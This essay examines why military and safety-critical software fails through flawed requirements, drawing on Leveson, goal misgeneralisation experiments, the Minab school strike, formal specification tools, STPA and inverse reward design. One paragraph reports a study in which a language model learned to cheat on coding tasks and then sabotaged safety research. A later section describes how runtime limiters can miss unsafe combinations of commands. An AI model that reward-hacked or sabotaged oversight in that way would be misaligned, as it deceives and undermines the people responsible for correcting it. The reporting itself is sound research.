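Those 10 include the Patriot clock, even though the battery had also run far longer than its planners expected. They also include the first Ariane 5 rocket, which broke up less than a minute after lift-off in 1996. Its guidance software came from Ariane 4 and failed when a number grew too large for the space the program gave it. The official inquiry found that the specification for the guidance unit left out Ariane 5's flight path, on which that number grew much faster. If both cases counted as missing requirements, the 40% would become 44%. The result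 depends partly on whether the analyst stops at the faulty line of code or asks why nobody noticed it.

Evidence about AI is thinner. In 2024 James Ryseff and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, interviewed 65 data scientists and engineers about why AI projects fail. The interviewees most often said that leaders had misunderstood or failed to explain the problem the AI was supposed to solve. This fits the pattern, but the study covered projects that fell short of expectations, not accidents, and engineers may be inclined to blame the people who gave them instructions.

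### Why Leveson expects this

Nancy Leveson, an accident researcher at MIT, attributes these results to a difference between hardware and software. A pump wears out and fails at an unpredictable moment, so an engineer can make a plant safer by installing a second pump. Software doesn't wear out, and a second copy will make the same mistake as the first. A program can be perfectly reliable, meaning it always performs its specified function under the specified conditions, and still kill people because the function was wrong or the conditions were different. Leveson concludes that most software-related accidents come from flawed requirements or from departures from the designers' assumptions.

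Leveson also thinks that investigators often stop too soon. In a paper on spacecraft accidents, she reports that several official inquiries implicated the software but never examined how it was developed. Such an inquiry would record "software error" as the cause even if the programmers had correctly followed a bad requirements document.

This argument places only part of the blame on the document. Leveson counts poor or missing specifications as one factor among many, and asks what in the organisation allowed them. Her list of factors in the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* includes flawed decision-making, poor reporting of problems and an ineffective safety programme. On her view, an investigator who found that the depot requirement omitted the village would still have to find out why nobody who approved it objected.

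### What could a reader have found at the time?

After any accident, someone can write a requirement that would have prevented it. If the absence of that requirement is enough to blame the requirements document, then every accident is a requirements failure, and calling it one is uninformative. Prokop's study is open to this objection because she included incidents where engineers could, in hindsight, have written the software differently.

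Later work on spacecraft strengthens the objection. In *Operational Anomalies as a Cause of Safety-Critical Requirements Evolution*, Lutz and Mikulski looked at how engineers changed the requirements for seven spacecraft after something had gone wrong in flight. Few of the earlier requirements had been wrong. Most changes dealt with rare events or made up for hardware that had failed or fallen short. Their *Ongoing Requirements Discovery in High-Integrity Systems* (2004) adds that engineers of complicated systems keep discovering requirements after deployment. It would be unfair to call a document defective just because someone had to add to it later.

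A fairer test is whether a competent reader who didn't know about the accident could have found the fault in the document, given the requirement, a description of the intended use and the knowledge available at the time. Using a checklist written beforehand would make it harder to rely on hindsight. *Checklist for Safety Critical Systems*, by Jaffe, Leveson and colleagues, includes checks on whether the document specifies, for every input, what the software does if the value is out of range or an expected input never arrives.

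The requirements for the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999, fail this test. The official review concluded that the craft had most likely mistaken the jolt of its legs unfolding for a landing and shut off its engines about 40 metres up. Engineers knew from tests that the legs could produce such a signal, but the software requirements did not mention it. A reader who had seen the test results and the requirements could have spotted the omission.

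The F-22 fighter is a harder case. During its first overseas deployment in 2007, a group of the aircraft lost navigation and communications when they crossed the International Date Line. Prokop doubts that anyone would normally write a requirement about the date line, and thinks a realistic test might have been a better way to find the problem. Still, a reader who knew that the aircraft would cross the Pacific and checked the extremes of every input would have considered longitude, which jumps from 180 degrees east to 180 degrees west at the date line.

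The requirement probably deserves little blame for the 2001 loss of NASA's X-43A, an experimental hypersonic aircraft. The engineers had relied on inaccurate models of how the aircraft would behave in flight, and a reader of the requirement who relied on the same models would have found nothing wrong. Prokop classes the loss as one of nine incidents that nobody could reasonably have foreseen.

Prokop's list of nine also includes the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people after software responded to a faulty sensor by pushing the nose down. But the danger was foreseeable. Congressional investigators reported in 2020 that a Boeing engineer had asked, years before the crashes, whether the system was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor.

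One weakness of the test is that a reader who lists 300 possible faults will probably include the real one, but no programme could act on all 300. A proper trial would mix documents from systems that failed with documents from systems that worked, and count the objections to each. If most readers raised about ten objections to a document, and these usually included the fault that caused the failure, the author would have little excuse for missing it.

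The depot requirement would fail if the reader had the concept of operations. A reader who knew that one soldier would be watching four depots, some of them near houses, would soon ask what else flies there. The reader might not think of a village if they had only the sentence about detecting 95% of approaches by five types of drone.

### A correct reward and the wrong aim

Leveson's argument depends on software doing what somebody wrote. A program that learns from rewards may do something else, even if the reward is right. In goal misgeneralisation, a program learns an aim that matches its reward during training but not in other situations, where it still pursues that aim competently.

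The best-known experiment used CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained a program that earned its reward only by getting the coin, which was always at the far right of the level. When they then moved the coin, the program still dodged the obstacles skilfully but often ran past the coin to the right-hand end. Putting the coin in random places in 2% of the training levels made this failure much rarer.

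Something similar could happen to the depot gun. Suppose its reward correctly gives points for stopping drones and subtracts enough for shooting at birds and toys. If every attacking drone in the simulator comes over the eastern ridge and everything harmless comes from the west, the gun may learn to shoot at whatever comes from the east. It would then score perfectly in the simulator but shoot at a child's toy that came from the east.

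*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, a 2025 paper by Karim Abdel Sadek and colleagues, explains why ordinary training can leave such an aim in place. If the wrong aim scores one point lower than the right one in a fraction α of the training situations, and the same in the rest, its average score is only α points below the best possible. If training stops once a program is within ε points of the best average, the wrong aim can survive whenever α is smaller than ε. When the two aims score differently in only one situation in a thousand, the wrong aim lowers the average by 0.001 points, a loss that training may never correct.

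The researchers proved that a different training goal avoids this problem. It minimises the program's regret, meaning its shortfall from the best possible score, in the situations where that shortfall is largest. A mistake that loses one point then counts in full, however rarely the situation arises. In simple grid games, practical methods based on this idea led to less goal misgeneralisation than ordinary training, though they did not always find the ideal solution.

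Experiments on language models also suggest that the reward does not fully determine what a model learns. In November 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic described a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks and then misbehaved in unrelated ways, for example by sabotaging safety research. When they added a sentence to the training instructions to tell the model that cheating was acceptable, it cheated just as much, but the wider misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%. The specification was partly at fault because the tasks rewarded cheating, but it was equally faulty in both versions, so the drop came from the change in instructions.

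The contractor should take most of the blame, along with whoever decided that the army didn't need to see the training scenarios. A competent reader of the gun's contract would find nothing wrong with a detection rate and a limit on false alarms, though one could argue that the army should have demanded training with drones from every direction. The fault would be visible only in the training scenarios, which the contractor chose because the contract left the method open.

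### The school in Minab

Bad data can also cause a system to fail, even when its specification is good. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. A UN mission reported 157 deaths and found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

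The building once belonged to a military base. The New York Times (2026) reports that a fence separated it from the base by 2016, and that it later had a painted sports field and pink and blue walls. The Defense Intelligence Agency still labelled it a military target when it passed the information to Central Command, which ran the war. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that the play area was visible on Google Earth by 2017. An analyst flagged the change in 2019, but those planning the strike never saw the note, according to a *Los Angeles Times* report summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.

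The planners used the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites the Pentagon's AI chief as saying that Maven combines information from radar, satellites, drones and other sources into one picture. Maven also identifies the unit best placed to strike a target and suggests how to do it. With its help, American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

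People disagree about how much the software contributed:

- President Trump at first blamed Iran for the strike. Defense Secretary Hegseth alleged in March that Iran was using schools to launch attacks.
- Current or former officials quoted anonymously in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed people. Reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target.
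- Officials involved in an unpublished Pentagon review told Bloomberg that the causes included old imagery, staff cuts and overreliance on AI. Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, relays this under a headline that makes AI sound like the only cause.
- Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, Outlook India reported in September in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*.

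Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site. David Petraeus, a retired general, believes that a human made the final decision. Both could be true, and neither would show whether Maven picked out the school itself or passed on an entry from an old list. It is also unclear whether Claude, which was reportedly built into Maven, played any part in the choice. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* reports that a chatbot apparently wasn't decisive, and Anthropic's chief executive said in June that he did not know. The Pentagon opened an investigation in March but had not released its findings by late November.

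This uncertainty is a problem for anyone who counts the causes of AI incidents. In April, OECD's *US Military Uses Palantir AI System in Iran War* (2026), an entry in a public incident monitor, linked the bombing to Maven's recommendations. An AI wrote the entry's summary. A researcher who tallied such entries would record a cause that investigators were still trying to establish.

A requirement might have stopped people from acting on the old label, though it could not have made the label true. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays CNN's finding that the Pentagon's targeting platform contained warnings to recheck old intelligence, which officials ignored for "expediency". Somebody had foreseen the danger, but users could evidently ignore the warnings and proceed. A competent reader could have asked what would happen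 in that case, and proposed that the platform block the release of any target that nobody had checked within a year.

Such a rule would have been practical. If a check takes an analyst half an hour, checking 1,000 targets takes 500 hours, which 21 analysts working round the clock could finish in about a day. But commanders who ignored the warnings might also have waived the rule, and then most of the blame would lie with them.

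The whole system's aim may also have been at fault. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official quoted in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), says the military uses these systems mainly to generate as many potential high-value targets as possible. The systems do not address whether more strikes bring victory. If Maven's requirements specified targets per hour and put no value on checking them, the requirement would deserve a larger share of the blame. Outsiders would need to see those requirements to know.

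### Weapons that nobody should specify

Some critics think this search for errors misses the point, because certain weapons would be wrong even if they did exactly what their buyers wanted. A 1995 international protocol bans lasers designed to blind people permanently. An army could write a flawless requirement for such a laser, with a range, a success rate and a test for each, and get exactly what it wanted, with no value misspecification. The governments that agreed to the ban objected to the weapon's purpose.

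Christof Heyns, then the UN's expert on unlawful killings, raised a similar objection to autonomous weapons in 2013. He argued that it might be wrong to let a machine decide whom to kill even if it could follow the law of war better than soldiers do, because a decision to kill someone should rest on human judgement. This objection would largely not apply to the depot gun as long as it fired only at drones, but it would apply, however few mistakes the gun made, to a version that fired at approaching soldiers.

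The usual reply is that war already kills people whom nobody has considered individually. An artillery crew shelling a wood doesn't know who is in it, so a soldier killed there has been given no more individual consideration than one shot by a machine. Heyns's supporters can answer that the crew at least decided to shell that wood on that day. A lower error rate wouldn't satisfy people who accept this answer, so for them, whether to build such a weapon has to be decided before anyone drafts the requirement.

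## Can requirements be written so that a machine does what was meant?

Even when people accept a weapon's purpose, as most would for a gun at a depot that fires only at drones, the people writing its requirements can try to leave less room for error. One way is to replace sentences with formulas, which a computer can check for contradictions.

### Sentences into formulas

The robot arm in the Department of Defense guidebook has two rules that no arm could follow together: "the arm shall not contact objects" and "the arm shall grasp the tool". People overlook the conflict because they assume the tool is an exception. To let a computer detect it, an engineer can write both rules in linear temporal logic, a notation for facts that change over time. G means "now and at every later moment", F means "now or at some later moment", ! means "not", and -> means "if … then".

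Let *c* stand for "the arm is touching an object" and *g* for "the arm is gripping the tool". The rules become G !*c* and F *g*. People take for granted that an arm gripping the tool is touching an object, but the engineer also has to add this fact, as G(*g* -> *c*).

A checker then searches for a sequence of moments in which all three formulas hold. F *g* requires a moment when the arm grips the tool. The added fact implies that the arm is touching an object at that moment, which G !*c* forbids. No sequence works, so the checker reports a contradiction. Without the added fact, it would report no contradiction, because the program would treat *c* and *g* as unrelated symbols.

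The engineer might repair the rule by listing the bench, the lamp and the cable as things the arm must avoid. The checker then finds no contradiction, and a related program can prove that the software never makes the arm touch any of the three. But if a technician reaches in for a dropped screw, the arm may hit the technician's hand. The proof is still correct, because no letter in the rule stands for a hand. "Touch nothing except the tool" would cover the hand, but it would also forbid the arm from brushing the bench the tool is lying on.

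Few requirements writers know temporal logic, so NASA built a free tool called FRET. *Formal Requirements Elicitation with FRET*, by Giannakopoulou, Pressburger and colleagues, describes how the writer uses a restricted form of English in which each sentence has one exact meaning. The sentence has fields for when the rule applies, what triggers it, how soon the system must respond and what it must do. "The gun shall stop when the operator presses the button" doesn't settle whether the gun must stop at once or within a second, and the timing field prompts the writer to choose. FRET turns the sentence into a temporal logic formula, explains it in words and a diagram, and lets the writer simulate cases. NASA says it can also check a set of requirements for consistency. Such a check could have found the contradictions in Middleton's formation rules, but not the problem of the robot waiting beside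 a broken vehicle.

Language models can do some of the translation from ordinary English into formal logic. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) gave six models 15 requirements from real software documents, five times each, and judged the 450 formulas by hand. With no special training, the models were right on 63% to 83% of single attempts, depending on the model. Stronger models have come out since.

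The errors matter more for weapons than the averages suggest. The models did well when a requirement had a plain trigger and response, even a long one. They did worst on two short requirements about who may do what, and rules of engagement consist largely of permissions and exceptions. One of the two requirements allowed a manual override except during radio silence or when radio waves might set off ordnance, and only 17% of its translations were correct. If *e* stands for either exception and *p* for "override is permitted", a typical wrong answer amounts to G(!*e* -> *p*). This permits the override when neither exception applies but doesn't forbid it otherwise, so a system that allowed it during radio silence would still comply. A correct translation also needs G(*e* -> !*p*), which forbids the override whenever an exception applies.

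A consistency check would pass the wrong formula because the formula contradicts nothing. Asking a second model might not catch the error either, since several models made the same mistake. A simulation is more likely to expose it, because the writer sees the operator override the system during radio silence and can object. Other researchers are changing how the models work. *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025) breaks a requirement's meaning into levels before translating it, and *LTLGuard* (2026) combines small language models with symbolic reasoning.

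### How could this command do harm?

People have to look for what the requirement omits, such as the possibility that a hand might enter the workspace, because no checker will find it for them. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) gives them a procedure. It is based on Leveson's theory that accidents can happen even when every component works as specified. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) divides the procedure into four steps. Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent and the hazardous states that could lead to them. They then draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system and what information each controller gets back. Next they ask how each command in the diagram could be unsafe, and finally why that might happen.

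For the depot gun, they might start with the command "fire":

| How a command can be unsafe | The "fire" command |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives it | A drone with explosives reaches the fuel tank |
| The system gives it in the wrong circumstances | The gun fires at a toy drone with a child beneath it |
| It comes too early, too late or out of order | The gun fires once the drone is over the village, and debris hits a house |
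| It lasts too long or stops too soon | The gun keeps firing after the drone has broken up, and shells land in the fields |

The gun's computer may classify the toy as a threat because it resembles an attacking drone and the computer has no information about where it took off. The operator could stop the shot, but has four depots to watch, and the screen may show only a red symbol with no picture. These explanations lead to different requirements. The gun could be required to track each object from take-off and get the operator's approval before firing at anything from the village, and the screen could be required to show the camera image. An enemy might then launch drones from the village, so the analysts would have to ask the same questions about the new rule.

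The US Missile Defense Agency used a version of this method on its own systems. *A System-Theoretic Hazard Analysis Methodology for a Non-advocate Safety Assessment* (Pereira, Lee and Howard, 2006) illustrates it with an invented interceptor and its "fire enable" command, which lets a launch station accept launch orders. The software sends this command when an operator enters "weapons free" and the system has at least one "active" track. Operators choose what makes a track inactive, such as a period without radar contact or a confirmed interception. If they deselect every option, old tracks stay active permanently, and an accidental "weapons free" enables the launcher when there is nothing to shoot at. Every component has worked as intended, but an "active" track no longer means that a target is present.

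In July 2023 the US Air Force flew an XQ-58A, a large jet drone, under the control of neural networks trained by reinforcement learning. *STPA Applied to a Neural Network-Controlled Aircraft* (Bowers and Thomas, 2024) describes the test team's analysis before the flight. One finding was that "autonomy mode" on the remote pilot's display did not always mean that the neural network was flying. MIT AeroAstro's *“Safety implications of autonomous vehicles” wins Best Paper* adds that a scripted manoeuvre for handing control back to the human, intended to be safe, introduced its own risks.

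According to the Department of Defense, the analysis uncovered 50 more safety-critical issues and led to 49 changes in the test procedures. The aircraft had already been through the mandatory safety reviews, so the method evidently found issues those reviews had missed. But no other team spent the same time on the aircraft with a different method, and a fresh group of experts might have found many of the 50 anyway. Bowers and Thomas recommend spending at least five days on a detailed analysis and doing it during design, because by the time of the flight tests some faults could be given only makeshift fixes.

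STPA does not produce probabilities, so a team with 50 issues still has to decide which ones to fix first. It also depends on the losses the team lists in the first step. Test engineers will think of losing the aircraft, but unless someone also lists harm to civilians, such as a child in a village, no one will ask which commands could cause it.

### Arguments and monitors

In an assurance case, a team must explain why its evidence is good enough. Like Arkin and colleagues' method for scoring a weapon's ethics, an assurance case breaks one large claim into smaller ones that evidence can support. The team must also record "defeaters", which are reasons the evidence might not support a claim. For the depot gun, one smaller claim might be that it recognises toy drones, with 500 test pictures as evidence. A defeater would be that all 500 show toys against a clear sky.

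A pass mark of 95 detections in 100 doesn't prompt that objection. But a neat argument can look stronger than it is. If a case depends on five independent claims and the team is 95% sure of each, the team should be only about 77% sure that all five are true. The Department of Defense acknowledges that overall confidence is hard to assess. The top claim matters most, because if it is only that the gun meets its specification, the argument can be faultless without mentioning the village.

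Engineers can also check rules while the machine is running, using a runtime monitor that takes over if the system is about to break a limit. The X-62A's filter did this for altitude, and Arkin's ethical governor would do it for the law of war. FRET can pass its formulas to monitoring tools. Monitoring works for a rule that begins with G, since a monitor can catch a breach when it happens, but a rule that begins with F needs a deadline. Without one, the monitor could never report a breach, because an arm that hasn't grasped the tool after a week might still do so the next day.

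A monitor can also work exactly as specified and still allow unsafe behavior if the people who wrote its limits made mistakes. The XQ-58A had limiters that kept each of the neural network's commands between a minimum and a maximum. Bowers and Thomas found that the limiters would allow commands that were each within limits but unsafe in combination. An airframe that can withstand a hard pull or a fast roll may not withstand both together. The limiters also had no record of earlier commands, so the network could have rocked the aircraft back and forth in ever larger swings.

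A monitor that takes over must have a safe action available. An aircraft can level its wings and climb, but a gun under attack has no equivalent, because holding fire to protect the village leaves the depot exposed.

### The written reward as evidence

All these remedies require someone to think of the toy, or at least of the limit that would protect the child. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposed a way for software to be careful about things its designer forgot. The software treats the written reward as evidence of what the designer wanted in the situations the designer had in mind. In other situations, it allows that the designer may have wanted something else.

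Let *v* be the reward that the designer wrote, *M* the training environment, and *w* a guess at what the designer really wanted. Each reward is a list of weights, such as points for each drone, bird or toy that the gun shoots. Training on *v* in *M* produces certain results, φ, such as ten drones and no birds, and *w*·φ is the score those results would earn if *w* were right. The probability of each guess is then

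*P*(*w* | *v*, *M*) ∝ *P*(*w*) × exp(β *w*·φ) / *Z*(*w*)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", *P*(*w*) is how likely the guess seemed beforehand, and β is how good the designer is assumed to be at writing rewards. *Z*(*w*) adds up the same exponential for the results of every reward the designer could have written. A guess becomes more likely if the results of the written reward score well under that guess compared with the results of the alternatives.

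Suppose the designer could choose between two rewards. The first penalises shooting birds, and in the simulator the gun shoots ten drones and no birds. The second gives points for birds, and the gun shoots ten of each. The designer chose the first. Assume a drone is worth 1 point. If the true value of a bird is −1 point, the two results are worth 10 and 0, and if it is +1 point, they are worth 10 and 20. With β at 0.5 and both bird values equally likely beforehand, the formula gives a probability of more than 99% that the designer wanted to spare birds.

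The simulator contains no toys, so the gun shoots none under either reward. A guess that subtracts 100 points for each toy shot therefore fits the designer's choice as well as one that subtracts nothing. If the software plans for the worst of the still-plausible guesses, it holds fire when a toy flies past.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the idea in a small grid world. The designer's map had dirt, grass and a target, and the test map also had lava, which the reward didn't cover. A robot that took the reward literally tended to drive through the lava, while one that used the new method and planned cautiously avoided it in the simplest version. In a harder version, the robot had no lava detector, only 50 numbers describing each square. The method still worked well when the designer had based the reward directly on those numbers. It did much worse when a classifier first sorted every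 square into dirt, grass or target, because the method then had only the classifier's labels to work from. A depot gun whose classifier knows only "drone" and "bird" would have the same problem, since the classifier may label the toy a drone before any cautious reasoning begins.

The method also avoids good surprises, such as a pot of gold that the designer didn't mention. In a war, an enemy who learned that the gun holds fire at unfamiliar objects could glue feathers to its drones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that the software would need to ask the designer follow-up questions. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) developed this idea by having the designer choose between several possible rewards, with the software picking the most informative comparisons. Such questions help at the design stage, but there is little time for them when a drone is 24 seconds away.

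Today's language models could improve the starting guesses, *P*(*w*). They were trained on enough text about children and toys to rate "toys don't matter" as unlikely, even if the simulator had none, though they would still have to recognise the toy.

### Learning by use

Soldiers sometimes discover what they want from a machine faster than anyone can write it down. In April 2024 Heather Somerville and Brett Forrest reported in *The Wall Street Journal* that small American drones had done poorly in Ukraine. Skydio, a Californian drone maker whose earlier model had struggled against Russian jamming, designed its next one after repeated visits to Ukrainian users. That year Russian forces began flying attack drones that trail a thin optical fibre, which carries the pilot's commands without radio. A radio jammer would have been useless against these drones, even if its buyer had spent a year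 perfecting the requirement for it.

The competitive trials at Fort Benning are meant to bring some of this into peacetime. But wartime drone makers have advantages that other programmes lack. Their products are cheap, they can release a new version within weeks, and pilots know within minutes if a drone has lost its signal.

Harm to outsiders is much harder to notice. The Department of Defense recommends continuing to test autonomous systems after acceptance, using data logs and user feedback, because many of the worst failures are very rare. Suppose a depot gun injures a bystander once in 2,000 nights. A 100-night trial would have about a 5% chance of revealing the problem. If the army then ran 50 guns every night for a year, it should expect about nine injuries.

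User feedback may make matters worse. Soldiers who see a drone get through will complain, and the vendor can satisfy them by lowering the decision threshold. The gun then fires at more birds and toys, but a farmer who finds shell fragments in his field has no way to complain to the vendor. After several rounds of feedback, the gun may suit its users very well but be more dangerous to everyone else than the original version.

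### Asking the neighbours

Value-sensitive design tries to give such people a part in the process. Batya Friedman and colleagues at the University of Washington developed it, starting in the 1990s. Designers list the "indirect stakeholders", people a system affects even though they never use it, and work out what those people might value. They then interview or observe these people and change the design accordingly.

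In a 2006 study by Friedman and colleagues, a large screen in an office showed live video of the public plaza it overlooked. The researchers surveyed 750 people crossing the plaza and interviewed another 120, some of them in the office. Most wanted some privacy even in a public place, and women were more concerned than men about the live video. The researchers could have missed much of this if they had asked only the office workers. The approach has also led to working software, including a tool for the Mozilla browser that showed people when websites were placing cookies on their computers.

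Its use on weapons has mostly been limited to finding out what people think. In 2017 the Dutch researcher Ilse Verdiesen surveyed military and civilian staff of the Dutch defence ministry. They were more anxious about autonomous weapons than about drones with human operators, and thought autonomous weapons showed less respect for the dignity of human life. These findings are useful to a ministry deciding what to buy, but the respondents were unlikely to live near such weapons, and their anxiety doesn't translate into a measurable requirement such as a false-alarm rate.

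A designer of the depot gun could ask the villagers more practical questions. They would know when children fly their toys and which path a wedding party takes, and the designer could use the answers to set the hours and sectors in which the gun must get permission before firing. The task is harder when the villagers want the gun not to fire after a drone has killed three soldiers. The philosopher Noëmi Manders-Huits objected in 2011 that value-sensitive design has no method of its own for settling such conflicts. Designers can use it to collect people's values, but somebody still has to decide whose should prevail.

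An army may also not know which village to ask until the gun arrives, and it can't interview people behind enemy lines. The army could talk to people who have lived near such guns elsewhere, and require whoever sets up the gun to speak to the neighbours before switching it on. An inspector could check that this happened by asking the villagers.
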